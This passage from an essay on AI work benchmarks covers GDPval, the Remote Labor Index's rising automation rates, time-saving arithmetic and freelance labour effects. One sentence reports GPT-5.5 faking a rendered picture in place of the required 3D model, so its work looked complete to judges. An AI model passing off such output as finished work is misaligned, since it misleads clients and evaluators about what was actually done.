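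This score still uses a pass mark, but that is less of a problem here than on a test where every model scores zero, because the standard varies between comparisons and the scores are already in the middle of the range. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the scores of OpenAI's models rose roughly linearly over time.

Ties count in the model's favour, so parity with the experts is a score above 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of comparisons, tied 14 per cent and lost 26 per cent. With that many ties, a model exactly as good as the experts would score 57 per cent. The judges also agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, and the blinding was imperfect. For example, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

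GDPval's tasks are also tidier than most office work. Each comes with full instructions and all the files the model needs, and the model can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out context. Brand and Burnham contrast GDPval with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law that hides the relevant files among unrelated ones. The best score on APEX-Agents was 30 per cent in February 2026, although its tasks take people only about two hours. Part of the difference may be because its designers revised tasks to make them harder for models.

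### How much time a worker saves

A model doesn't have to match professionals to be useful to them. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model, checks the result and does the job personally if the result isn't good enough. Suppose the job takes $H$ hours, checking takes $r$ hours, and the model's work is acceptable with probability $w$. With a single try, and ignoring the model's own running time, the expert spends on average

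$$r + (1-w)H$$

hours. For a seven-hour job with one hour of checking, a model that succeeds 47.6 per cent of the time reduces this to 4.7 hours. The expert breaks even when $w = r/H$, or 14 per cent here. If checking took four hours, the model would have to succeed 57 per cent of the time before it saved anything.

Such figures are calculated from assumed behaviour. In a controlled study, researchers would instead randomly assign jobs to be done with or without AI, and time both. The times would include hours lost to bad suggestions, and checking the finished work would catch mistakes people missed. Researchers also wouldn't need to set a pass mark, because working time can fall gradually. But these studies measure AI as an assistant, so a large gain in speed wouldn't show that AI could do the job alone.

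### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) test whether AI can do whole projects alone. They bought 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis. The projects took people 29 hours on average and had a median price of $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

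| Date | Best system | Projects passed | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

A straight line through the first two scores would have reached 50 per cent about nine years later, but the best score was over 41 per cent within nine months. In March 2025, before this index existed, Erdil warned that the AI systems of the time would do very badly on a good test of remote work, and that a linear extrapolation from their scores might put success decades away. The result supports his objection to extrapolating from what AI can already do, though it doesn't show that economic growth will follow.

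The automation rate counts only projects that meet a strict standard, and at launch it barely separated the systems. Manus passed six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked judges which of two AI systems had come closer to finishing each project. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, with the human freelancers fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 411, which means judges would prefer Manus's work to Gemini's about 64 per cent of the time. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, so the ratings showed improvement that the automation rate mostly missed, but they couldn't show how soon the systems would pass more projects.

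The latest score calls for some caution. It comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article on the November ranking. A ranking by Scale Labs, part of the company that co-developed the index, gives the same scores as the article for the next three models but doesn't include Fable 5.2. The second-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 21.3 per cent, so much of the recent rise depends on a single system.

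The test conditions improved as well. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, systems had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. Better conditions can't explain all of the improvement, because Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 under nearly the same ones. However, Fable 5 had a larger budget, up to $150 a project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.

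An employer who pays for failed attempts needs a fairly high success rate before automating the work is cheaper than hiring a freelancer. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950 including the failures, compared with an average freelance price of $633. The actual cost was lower, since most projects finished within the budget.

The Center for AI Safety says that the automation rate doubles every three months, which fits the first and last rows of the table. Welingelichte Kringen points out that the doubling can't continue, because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Human level on this measure lies somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent, because a second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do worse than the first.

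Judging the work is also harder than it looks from the figures. The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time at launch, but two judges who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would agree about as often. The researchers did recheck every apparent success. In the July tests, an automated judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 per cent when people gave it 6.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

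The index also tests whether human working time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on projects that took freelancers longer, and if anything slightly better. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Time horizons may therefore be a useful measure within software but not across a mix of occupations.

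Some newer tests report partial credit as well as a pass rate. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9 per cent and averages 77.4. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 pass the same number of tasks, but Kimi's average is almost 3 points higher.

### Why completed tasks don't add up to automated jobs

In May 2025, the best AI systems could complete about half of METR's hour-long tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them themselves. Ho gives three main reasons for this, besides the possibility that people were slow to use AI.

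Time horizons vary between kinds of work, as METR also found. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about two minutes, people succeeded 73 per cent of the time and the best AI system a little over 40 per cent. Ho expected this gap to close within months, so it illustrates differences between fields rather than a lasting limit. Many jobs also require a success rate well above 50 per cent.

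The third reason is missing context, which Ho illustrates with his own emails. An AI system following up on a conversation about a project would need access to what people had said in person, and one answering a message about a possible job would need information about what Ho wanted. Better writing ability wouldn't supply this context. Somebody would have to record conversations, protect the recordings and persuade colleagues to accept being recorded.

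Ho also argues that AI could not automate the economy just by doing every one-second task, even though people can split larger tasks into smaller ones. Each piece of a split project depends on decisions made in the others, and it becomes hard to tell which piece caused a failure. A list of completed pieces is therefore weak evidence that AI can coordinate them.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out long exchanges with clients and the wider business that a project belongs to. If AI saturates both tests, Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking the results, as programmers already do with coding agents.

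### What has changed at work so far

Speeding up one step of a job may change the final output only a little. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Suppose that writing code used to be 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and that AI made it 2.8 times as fast without changing the rest. The total work per release would fall by 23 per cent, enough for 30 per cent more releases. Even if coding became instant, releases would rise by only 56 per cent unless people also sped up testing, design and decisions about what to build. This is one possible explanation for the gap, but some of the extra code may also have been of little use.

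Adoption is rising more slowly than the scores on these tests. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. This share is also a threshold metric, since a firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts. Nor does it show why the other firms don't use AI. In a 2025 survey that Ho cites, 27 per cent of respondents had never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58 per cent said the tools weren't helpful, required or used for their work, and only 14 per cent said they didn't understand how to use them.

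Freelance work allows a closer comparison because the Remote Labor Index draws on the same market. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 per cent in the work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' profiles, education and past ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and their hourly rate became a better one.

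At the end of that period, the best AI system could complete only about 4 per cent of the index's projects. So demand had started to fall while AI was still failing almost all whole projects, perhaps because clients could do small jobs themselves with AI's help. The comparison is loose, since the index leans towards design and video, and language models affect writing more directly. But it suggests that AI may affect workers even when the automation rate is low.

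Other freelancers may be gaining. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. This is consistent with a shift in demand as well as with a loss, although both organisations have a commercial interest in the finding.

Changes in employment can also have causes unrelated to AI. The Netherlands had 62,000 fewer self-employed workers in 2026 than a year earlier, and Welingelichte Kringen attributes most of the fall to stricter checks on employers who pass off staff as freelancers. The number of self-employed young people in creative and language occupations fell from 13,000 to 11,000. The national statistics office doesn't say whether AI contributed.
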